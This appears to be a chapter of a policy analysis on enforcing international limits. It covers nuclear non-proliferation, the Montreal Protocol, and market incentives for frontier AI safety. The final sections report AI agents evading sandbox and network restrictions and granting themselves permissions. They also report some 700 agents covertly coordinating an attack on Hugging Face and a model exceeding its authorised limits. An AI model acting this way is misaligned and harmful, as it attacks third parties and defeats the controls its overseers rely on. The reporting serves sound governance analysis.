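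Even allies resisted these controls. France had not joined the NPT, so the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had to bring it into the suppliers' group separately, and the exporters adopted only the controls that all of them would accept. West Germany resisted American pressure to cancel its 1975 agreement to sell nuclear technology to Brazil.

### How did South Korea give up its bomb programme?

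Bell (2023) attributes the success of American non-proliferation policy partly to the country's military, economic and civilian nuclear power, which let it change what other governments stood to gain or lose from building a bomb. South Korea was unusually exposed to this non-market leverage in the 1970s.

President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea. His government arranged to buy a Canadian reactor and a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. India's test made American officials more suspicious of such purchases, and they soon concluded that Park wanted a bomb.

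Declassified American records show that Canada and the United States both put pressure on South Korea. Canada made its reactor sale depend on South Korea's ratifying the NPT, which it did in April 1975. The United States held up financing for another reactor and urged France to cancel its sale of the plant. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned the South Koreans that the plant could endanger their whole relationship with the United States, including military protection. He also raised the possibility of closer cooperation on civilian nuclear power. In January 1976 South Korea gave up the French plant.

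The threat was powerful because South Korea relied on American troops to deter an attack from the North. But Park wanted a bomb because he doubted American protection, so carrying out the threat would have given him a stronger reason to build one. When President Jimmy Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw the remaining ground troops, South Korean officials again spoke publicly of a nuclear option. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979. American protection was a substitute for a South Korean bomb only while South Korea believed in it.

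The United States was less strict with countries whose help it needed. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the matter aside for now. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, discuss evidence that the United States made deals with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan after failing to stop their programmes. It asked them not to test a weapon or declare that they had one. This may have limited the damage, but it also showed other governments that a useful ally could break the rule and keep American support.

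### Did one superpower enforce the treaty, or two?

The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that the United States did more than any other country to create the nuclear nonproliferation regime and persuade others to join. She expects countries that share many US interests and values to be the easiest to persuade. A diplomatic request may be enough for an ally like Japan, while a less friendly country may need a personal appeal from the president or a material reward. The United States uses threats against adversaries such as Cuba, but these often fail.

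Gibbons's critics accept much of this but question how well her cases support it. In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), Tom Sauer counts American success in seven of her eleven cases and failure in three. He considers the remaining case, Cuba's decision to join the NPT in 2002, unproven because Cuba may have wanted nuclear energy. Gibbons replies that governments rarely admit to giving in to an enemy, and that Cuba joined while the United States was accusing it and Iraq of having banned weapons.

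In the same roundtable, Nicholas Miller objects that Gibbons understates the role of coercion. The United States and Canada hinted to Japan, a close ally, that it might lose nuclear supplies if it did not ratify the treaty. Gibbons agrees and suggests that Washington threatens its friends in private and its adversaries in public. Her account is therefore closer to the coercive version of hegemonic stability theory than it first appears.

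Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue instead that the United States and the Soviet Union had to enforce the treaty together. Most countries complied voluntarily because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, and the rest were few enough that the superpowers could coerce them. But each superpower had to know that the other would not exploit its restraint. If the United States had stopped an ally from getting the bomb while the Soviet Union armed one of its own, the United States would have weakened its own side.

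In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the site, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and it called off the test. The United States had missed the preparations and the Soviet Union had little influence over South Africa, so each needed the other's help.

The timing of the treaty gives Coe and Vaynman some support. They argue that the superpowers could have promoted it in the 1950s, but both still saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. They changed their minds after France and China acquired the bomb and became more difficult allies. Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald, explains the change differently. He thinks both sides wanted to stabilise Europe because the Soviet Union could strike American territory by the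 1960s, and that Moscow especially feared a West German bomb. Cameron (2020) similarly argues in *What History Can Teach* that arms control helped the superpowers contain challenges to their joint dominance. All three explanations imply that American power alone did not produce the treaty. The United States was relatively stronger in the 1950s, but less interested in a treaty.

The nuclear non-proliferation regime became stronger after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which suggests that it did not need two superpowers. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) points to the Additional Protocol and other American-sponsored controls. It also examines the 1995 conference on extending the NPT, where many countries wanted to make the extension conditional on progress towards disarmament. The United States obtained an indefinite extension without that condition, something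 the two superpowers together had been unable to get in the original negotiations.

Gibbons's account explains this period better. According to Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, reluctant countries could escape pressure during the Cold War by threatening to side with the other superpower or by making themselves useful against it. Soviet behaviour fits this pattern too. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because India could help to balance China. Still, the United States had help in winning the 1995 extension. Michal Onderco argues in the roundtable on Gibbons's book that European governments were essential, and Gibbons agrees that they were especially important.

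Coe and Vaynman could reply that a lone superpower does not need a rival's cooperation because no rival is strong enough to exploit its restraint. The years after 1991 therefore show that joint enforcement is not always necessary, but they do not show that one superpower can enforce a limit while another protects the violators. Both accounts could be right about different periods. The superpowers had to agree while each could protect its clients, and American leadership was enough for about two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed.

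Russia and China have since regained some of the power to obstruct enforcement. In a January 2026 brief, the Quincy Institute describes them as spoilers of sanctions they once supported. Gibbons argues that the regime needs "a powerful backer", though not necessarily the United States. If enforcement fails while Washington is still trying hard, there will be a stronger case that joint enforcement held the regime together, but if American commitment declines at the same time, it will again be difficult to separate the effect of joint enforcement from that of American leadership.

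In both accounts, US behavior can be explained by self-interest. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue that the United States wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons because each new nuclear power reduced US freedom to act. Its private benefit from the rule was large enough to justify most of the effort, as in the earlier example of a state that receives 40 percent of the benefit.

### Who wanted an ozone treaty?

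Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Two years later, industrial countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the protocol's members decided to end that use by 2000.

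The United States had an unusually strong reason to cut CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), cites US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. If the United States cut its CFCs alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. These sums depend on projections far into the future, but even if they are many times too high, the country would have gained by acting alone, which is the condition for what Olson called a privileged group.

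American diplomats did much to build support for the Montreal Protocol. They proposed eventual cuts of 95 percent, while the European Community, whose companies exported CFCs, wanted a freeze. The two sides compromised on a 50 percent cut. Members of Congress also threatened to restrict imports from countries that did not control CFCs, which gave American negotiators leverage.

The American chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there were a market for them. Substitutes would be more expensive than CFCs, so few customers would switch without a rule. A purely American rule would have let DuPont's foreign rivals keep selling the cheaper CFCs abroad.

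DuPont seems to have pursued CFC substitutes in response to the prospect of regulation. It stopped most of its research on them around 1980, when regulation looked less likely, and resumed it only in 1986. Some Europeans suspected instead that the company already had substitutes and wanted the treaty to create demand for them. In March 1988 DuPont told three senators that the evidence did not justify ending CFC production. Later that month, after an international scientific review found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere as well, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Commercial interest made the treaty easier to agree and carry out, but government action had created much of that interest.

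### Why did almost everyone join?

Although the United States was willing to act against CFCs, some other countries still lacked a reason to do so. Demand for refrigerators was rising quickly in China and India, and CFCs were the cheapest way to cool them. Manufacturers could also have moved their factories to countries outside the treaty and shipped the products back.

The protocol prevented this by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them and, later, selling CFCs to them. Members also had to ban imports from them of certain products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the protocol's limits.

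Barrett argues that these restrictions changed the kind of problem countries faced. Suppose there are 11 equal countries. As in the earlier example of delaying an AI model, a country that acts loses 10 points, and every country, including that one, gains 6, so no country joins. Now suppose that members restrict trade with non-members, and that both sides lose 1 point for each trading relationship this breaks.

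If n of the other ten countries are members, a country that joins loses trade with 10 − n countries but keeps its trade with n. Joining therefore changes its total by

6 − 10 − (10 − n) + n = 2n − 14.

| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining without trade restrictions | Gain from joining with trade restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −14 |
| 5 | −4 | −4 |
| 7 | −4 | 0 |
| 8 | −4 | 2 |
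| 10 | −4 | 6 |

With the restrictions, a country does better by joining once at least eight others have joined. If few have joined, the restrictions make membership even less attractive, because a lone member cuts itself off from everyone else. The treaty can therefore fail completely or attract everyone, depending on how many countries expect others to join.

Negotiators dealt with this by having the protocol take effect only after 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. In the example, if the treaty takes effect only once it has nine members, each member knows that eight others are in, so no country risks joining with too few others.

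Members must also be willing to enforce the restrictions, even though they lose trade by doing so. Barrett points out that they had a reason to, because imports from non-members would have undone their cuts and taken business from their manufacturers. A threat to cut off trade is less believable when the countries making it gain nothing by carrying it out.

Poorer countries also got extra time and money. They could delay the required cuts by ten years, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay the additional costs of switching. This gave them a financial reason to join, in addition to avoiding the restrictions on countries that stayed out. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

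It is hard to tell how much the restrictions contributed, because a successful threat rarely has to be carried out. Accounts of the protocol often cite South Korea, which had been expanding its CFC production but joined in 1992 to protect its exports. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, are more sceptical about the treaty as a whole. They found that many countries cut their emissions early and by more than the original protocol required, which suggests they were mostly following their own interests. That finding fits the rich countries of the late 1980s better than those that joined later with help from the fund.

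### Which features made the limits enforceable?

Outsiders could detect violations of both agreements, though not equally quickly. Nuclear inspectors hope to notice missing plutonium within a month. Scientists who measure CFCs in the air around the world reported in 2018 that emissions of one type had been rising since about 2012, which showed that someone was violating the ozone agreement. It took them another year to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

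Having few suppliers also helped both agreements. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and a few countries sold the equipment for making plutonium or enriching uranium. Governments could monitor these suppliers more easily than they could monitor every user. Acceptable substitutes also reduced what users had to give up. A refrigerator manufacturer could buy another coolant, and South Korea could rely on American troops instead of building nuclear weapons.

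Governments agreed that CFCs were harmful once scientists had measured the ozone loss and linked it to the chemicals. They agreed less about nuclear weapons. Most countries wanted to prevent new nuclear powers, but many thought the existing ones were dangerous too, and the nuclear powers' broken promise to disarm still causes resentment. Detecting a nuclear programme is also not enough to stop it. The United States knew about Pakistan's but had higher priorities. The ozone treaty depended less on any one government's discretion because it required every member to restrict trade with non-members.

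Frontier AI has few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the AI supply chain. Large training runs also need data centres that are hard to hide, though better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make them easier to conceal. But seeing a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, or whether the resulting model is dangerous. Substitutes are a greater problem, because a government that fears a rival will keep a better model would find a less capable one a poor replacement. Guaranteed access to another country's models might help, but only if that government trusted the guarantee. Governments also disagree about how likely a disaster is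 and which models could cause one, so they have less reason to accept a costly limit than the countries that had seen measurements of the ozone hole.

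## Do markets reward frontier AI developers for safety?

Customers reward some kinds of safety. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) deletes a company's files, the company will probably look for another supplier. But international safety cooperation is mostly about preventing harm to people other than the customer, and customers who want reliable products won't necessarily pay to protect those people.

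Customers who want a safe product may also fail to recognise one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that customers can judge the safety of a complex AI model no better than that of aviation software. They could wait to see which models fail, but that is dangerous when failures are irreversible.

Safety can be hard to sell even to the people it protects. Arbel (2026) recalls in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Three years later, Volvo introduced the three-point belt and let competitors copy it, and it later became one of the best-known brands in the industry. Arbel wants American AI companies to follow Volvo's example. But a seat belt protects the person who pays for it, while a model that refuses to help an attacker protects a stranger, so Volvo's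 success is weak evidence about whether anyone will pay extra for such a model.

Some faults in AI models threaten both customers and other people. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which reports models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Such an agent could harm the company using it and anyone else whose computers it might reach, so customers who insist on obedient agents unintentionally protect other people too. Their demand for obedience does not prevent misuse, because a model that obeys a criminal is doing what its customer wants.

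### Will insurers do for AI what they do for shipping?

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) identifies four ways markets can reward careful developers: insurance, auditing, procurement (the purchasing rules of large buyers) and due diligence (the checks investors make before investing). They argue that uncertainty about risk keeps many companies from adopting AI, so a developer that can show its product is safe should win business. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

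When insurers raised premiums for commercial property in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs to get better rates. An AI insurer could similarly charge less to a company that used a well-tested model.

So far, many insurers have tried to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, released three optional clauses that each remove some AI coverage from the general liability policies that businesses buy (Insurance Journal, 2026).

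| Clause | Harm from generative AI that the policy no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the part of the policy on products and completed work |

In 2025 another insurer, Berkley, introduced a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals against lawsuits. It rules out claims over any use or development of AI, and over a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

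By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law. State regulators had approved more than 41 percent of such filings and rejected less than 1 percent, according to figures in Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. A filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion, and as of July nobody knew how many insurers were using them. Some may leave them out because a policy without AI cover is harder to sell, or may offer the cover for an extra premium.

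Insurance News reports that most insurers worldwide use ISO's expertise in policy wording. Private companies can therefore spread a common rule across borders without a treaty, much as the shipping insurers do. But a blanket AI exclusion applies equally to businesses that choose the safest available model and those that choose the least safe, whereas a property owner who replaces the roof pays less for insurance. The exclusion may discourage companies from using AI at all, but it gives developers no reason to compete on safety.

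These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. AI developers have ordinary corporate insurance, but it is small compared with what they might owe. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that specialist insurers put the leading developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, one of the few companies that insure errors by AI models, covers up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it.

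National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic's policies have already failed to fully cover a smaller loss, the $1.5 billion copyright settlement it agreed to, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

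The present exclusions may be a step toward a separate market for AI insurance. Ordinary policies once covered cyberattacks by default because nobody had thought to exclude them. Insurers then excluded them, and a separate cyber insurance market developed. According to Moreira Tomei and colleagues, cyber insurers now charge companies with weak security more or refuse to cover them. AI insurance has begun to work this way on a small scale, since insurers often test a model in simulations before they cover it. A policy then gives outsiders some evidence that an independent party has examined the product, even if it covers far less than the possible loss.

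Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the American government to help the AI insurance market grow, mainly because businesses will be slow to adopt AI they cannot insure. Even if the market solved this problem, it would do little for international safety unless premiums also reflected harm to third parties.

### What do auditors, buyers and investors ask for?

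An audit can improve a product, as it did at the video-call company Zoom. Zoom's use surged during the Covid-19 pandemic, and critics found weaknesses in its encryption. The company hired outside security firms to examine its systems and then strengthened the encryption. Customers had reason to care because the weaknesses exposed their own calls.

Auditing a frontier model is harder, because developers can choose tests that flatter their products. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite research listing 43 questionable practices that let AI researchers misrepresent a system's abilities without outright misconduct. An auditor whom the developer selects and pays has the same conflict of interest as the classification society that certified the tanker *Erika*.

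In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than those who test a finished model. But both promises are voluntary, and a developer that withdrew one would lose only the business and funding that its customers and investors chose to withhold.

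Large buyers can set standards for their suppliers. The American military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, requires its suppliers to meet detailed rules on security and reporting, and foreign suppliers accept them to win contracts. Walmart and Apple impose their own standards on factories in many countries. AI has no comparable standard that buyers generally accept. Some AI companies have instead promised to pay their customers' legal losses without limit, and Anthropic's prospectus discloses such promises. These promises give the developer a reason to prevent faults that could get its customers sued, such as copyright infringement, but they also give customers less reason to check for those faults themselves.

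A government acts as a customer when it refuses to buy an untested model, and uses market-access leverage only when it stops others from buying one. Arbel proposes something in between, a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent for anyone who buys AI services with a safety certificate. Foreign developers could qualify too, as Korean and Japanese manufacturers did when the United States rewarded buyers of energy-efficient products. Taxpayers would then pay to protect people other than the buyer, which ordinary customers don't do. But government purchasing can also work against safety, because an important buyer can demand weaker safeguards as well as stronger ones.

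Investors look at risk too, but mainly at risk to their own money. Moreira Tomei and colleagues express this as

risk-adjusted value = E − λσ,

where E is the expected profit, σ measures how uncertain the profit is, and λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. Suppose a hasty developer has an expected profit of 12 and an uncertainty of 10, while a careful one has 10 and 4. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values the hasty developer at 7 and the careful one at 8. During a boom investors worry less. If λ falls to 0.2, the hasty developer is worth 10 and the careful one 9.2, so the money goes to haste. Harm to strangers does not enter the formula at all unless someone makes the developer pay for it.

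After its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP lost 55 percent of its market value, or $105 billion, and paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and settlements. Moreira Tomei and colleagues credit investors with pushing the company to disclose its risks and improve its safety. But investors would have had less to fear if courts and governments had not made BP pay. Investors also acted only after the spill, which would be too late for the worst AI accidents.

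Anthropic's share offering tested whether investors would respond to AI risks before any harm occurred. The prospectus warned of rogue agents and uninsurable disasters, yet investors reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were available. They may have admired the company's candour or thought its competitors were no safer, but the warnings did not leave Anthropic short of capital.

### How much of a disaster would the developer pay for?

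All four channels are limited because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion a year, so a safety measure that halves the chance is worth $25 billion a year to society. But the developer can lose only $800 billion, so its own expected loss is $8 billion a year, and the same measure saves it $4 billion a year.

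If the measure costs $10 billion a year, society would gain $15 billion from it, but the developer would lose $6 billion, so a company that cares only about profit will refuse. Askell and colleagues likewise say that companies may give too little weight to disasters whose damage exceeds what they could pay. Threatening to take away customers, insurance and investment all at once does not help, because the company can lose no more than its own value.

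The gap shrinks as the developer grows. The measure would save a developer worth $1.4 trillion $7 billion a year. But the example also assumes that a disaster would certainly cost the company everything. If victims could prove the company's responsibility only half the time, the saving would fall by half.

A law could require developers to insure against the harm they could not pay for themselves. In the table, the insurer charges a fair premium, equal to its expected average yearly payout, and halves the premium when the risk halves.

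| Compulsory cover beyond the developer's own $0.8 trillion | Premium before the measure | Saving on the premium | Developer's total saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion |
| $4.2 trillion | $42 billion | $21 billion | $25 billion |

Complete insurance would solve the problem in theory, because the developer would save exactly as much as society by preventing harm. It would also guarantee compensation for victims and give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer before a disaster.

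Nobody can buy such a policy, however. Munich Re's limit is $50 million, a hundred-thousandth of the harm in the example. The developer could easily pay that sum, so insuring it adds an inspection but puts no new money at stake. Compulsory cover would make more difference for small companies, which could otherwise go bankrupt and leave even modest claims unpaid. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest increasing capacity with catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could raise far more than a single insurer can offer, though trillions would still be a lot to raise from investors who have no record of past AI disasters to judge the odds by.

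Insurance also rewards safety only if the insurer can tell which measures reduce the risk. If it cannot, it charges careful and careless developers the same premium.

Some people in the industry want the American government to cover the largest losses. Doing so for free would make the problem worse. If the government paid for all losses above $50 billion, for example, the developer would gain only $0.25 billion a year from halving the risk. The government could charge a premium that depended on safety, as an insurer would, but it would need the knowledge of AI risk that insurers lack.

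### What does competition add?

Limited liability would distort a developer's choices even if it had no competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the separate effect of a race, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

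A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much the team minds losing. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

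s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ set at 1, the chance of a disaster is:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

Nobody in the model wants a disaster, and every team would be safer if they all slowed down. More competitors and stronger enmity each make the outcome worse. Heavier liability would help by making it worse to cause a disaster relative to losing the race, but it would have to outweigh the prize for winning.

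Information also makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67 percent if each knows its rival's as well. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners on safety. In the earlier example of two states that punish cheating, better information made cooperation easier because each state could see whether the other was keeping an agreement. Armstrong's teams have no agreement to check. Joint tests of frontier models could have both effects, since they might show that a rival has kept its promise and also that it has nearly caught up.

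The model describes one race with one winner and is based on the assumption that safety slows developers down. Askell and colleagues apply the idea to companies that may compete indefinitely. They acknowledge that being first may not bring a lasting advantage, because followers can learn from the leader's research, and that this would make the race less intense.

Askell and colleagues also argue that drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market first, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety a company needs to be profitable. AI companies would find it easier to raise that minimum together if they trusted one another, had much to gain from restraint and had a lot to lose if nobody was careful. It would also help if a company lost little by being the only one to restrain itself and gained little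 by being the only one to cheat. Of all these conditions, limiting the loss from restraint by one company alone is the hardest to meet in frontier AI, since a developer that waits while others continue may fall behind for good.

### Can a government create the missing market?

Several proposals would have a government create demand for safety checks and leave private companies to supply them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called this a regulatory market. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and require each developer to hire one of several licensed private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to meet the target.

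In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model how the government should pay these regulators. In their model, a strict regulator spends 1 unit more than a lax one and catches 60 percent of unsafe developers, while the lax one catches none. Some developers behave safely only when they see that their regulator is strict.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails to keep developers safe. Developers behave when a strict regulator is watching, so that regulator catches nobody, receives no bounty and loses the 1 unit it spent on testing. A lax regulator also catches nobody but spends nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing in good tests, and developers go back to neglecting safety.

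Bova and colleagues recommend paying each regulator unless the government discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe developer. With a payment of 1.2, being strict is worthwhile, because a strict regulator ends up with 0.2, while a lax one loses its payment and ends up with 0. But the government needs its own way of finding the cases that regulators missed, so it cannot leave the whole task to the market. The payment also fails if developers stay unsafe whatever the regulator does. A strict regulator then keeps its payment only if it catches both of the model's two competing developers, which happens 36 percent of the time, so it loses about 0.57 on average.

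Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. A developer that earned a certificate could not be sued for harm caused by people who misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission found that a private body had ignored violations, it could revoke that body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose its protection. This risk would give careful developers a reason to avoid lenient certifiers.

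Ball prefers this to ordinary lawsuits partly because victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus injured an American, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had contributed little to the harm. Lawsuits can therefore burden American developers more than the foreign companies that build on their models.

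Under Ball's plan, a developer that fails an audit loses its protection from lawsuits. Losing it matters to a company with assets and customers in the United States, but very little to one that American courts cannot reach. Private auditors may work across borders more easily than governments, as Ball argues, but the penalty still depends on American courts. He expects the United States to develop the system at home first and export it when other countries are interested.

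The plan also removes part of the incentive in the limited-liability example. If misuse accounts for the whole risk, a certified developer no longer gains $4 billion a year by halving it. It gains only by doing enough to keep its certificate, so how much it reduces the risk depends on how good the audit is. Victims can still sue over accidents inside the company, such as a model escaping during testing and attacking another company.

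Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, point out that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law settles who is liable. They describe an Ohio bill that would have courts presume a developer took reasonable care if a licensed verifier had checked it, though a victim could still prove otherwise. That protection is weaker than Ball's, so the developer has more to lose. They also suggest that governments could accept verification from any country in a trusted network, which would let a small state rely on a larger one's inspectors.

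California has considered two bills of this kind since 2025. SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and its original version offered certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. In a voluntary market, developers have little reason to buy an audit and customers have little reason to trust one. SB 813 addresses the first problem and AB 1405 the second.

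A government could also reward safety without waiting for an accident. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a limit on the total computing power available for the largest training runs, with permits that developers can trade. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits. Suppose a run normally requires 1,000 permits at $100,000 each. A careful developer might need only 800 and a careless one 1,500, so the careful developer would pay $70 million less per run. This avoids the limited-liability problem, because developers pay for risk in advance rather than out of whatever remains after a disaster. But it needs a regulator to set the limit, judge the safeguards and notice when a developer splits one large run into several small ones. It also wouldn't cover developers in countries without the limit.

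### Who made developers slow down in 2026?

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for situations where it had no significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The racing model would predict this, since a developer loses the most by pausing when a rival is close. Investors do not seem to have minded much, given the demand for Anthropic's shares later that year.

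The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July is a better test of market discipline, because the harm was public and the victim was another company. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working separately on a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

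There is little sign that customers leaving in protest hurt OpenAI's sales. Press reports put its annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August and nearly $70 billion in late September, though the second figure, from Axios, relies on unnamed sources. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI also launched a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, which may have attracted more customers than the attack drove away. But if one product launch can offset the loss of customers, that loss is unlikely to discipline a company.

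Political pressure may have caused the August pause, but the timing only partly supports this. Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into the attack in September, after the pause. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating several AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so that investigation may have had some influence. OpenAI also had a simpler reason to pause, because it had lost control of its agents and needed to find out how.

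In another incident, on 20 September, an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI then shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

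Of these cases, customers are most likely to have influenced the shelved release. A business would hesitate to buy an agent that ignores its limits, so shelving the release could protect both OpenAI's sales and the public. The training pauses are harder to explain this way, because customers do not see how a company trains its models. After its own models had broken into other organisations, Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

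In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which a company can do alone without falling far behind. Slowing down alone is riskier, and competitors who agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law. Antitrust law had already discouraged the chemical industry from punishing members that ignored its code.

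Both companies asked for legislation. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, and Anthropic again asked for compulsory checks when it announced its training delay in November (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). If they expected customers to reward caution, they would have less need for a law that forced it on their competitors. But they may also expect a law to burden smaller companies more than themselves, so the requests don't prove that they are motivated by safety.

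Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed a Muse model on its own because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta's delay shows that a company can wait without an agreement. But companies often have a commercial reason to fix a product before selling it, so the delay does not show that a company would keep waiting once the product is good enough for customers and the remaining danger falls on other people.

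None of these pauses seems to have spread to China. DeepSeek released an experimental model three days after OpenAI announced its August pause, according to Bloomberg. TechNode reported that Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November. The nearest Chinese counterpart is Moonshot's limit on cyberattacks, which has no known connection with the American pauses.

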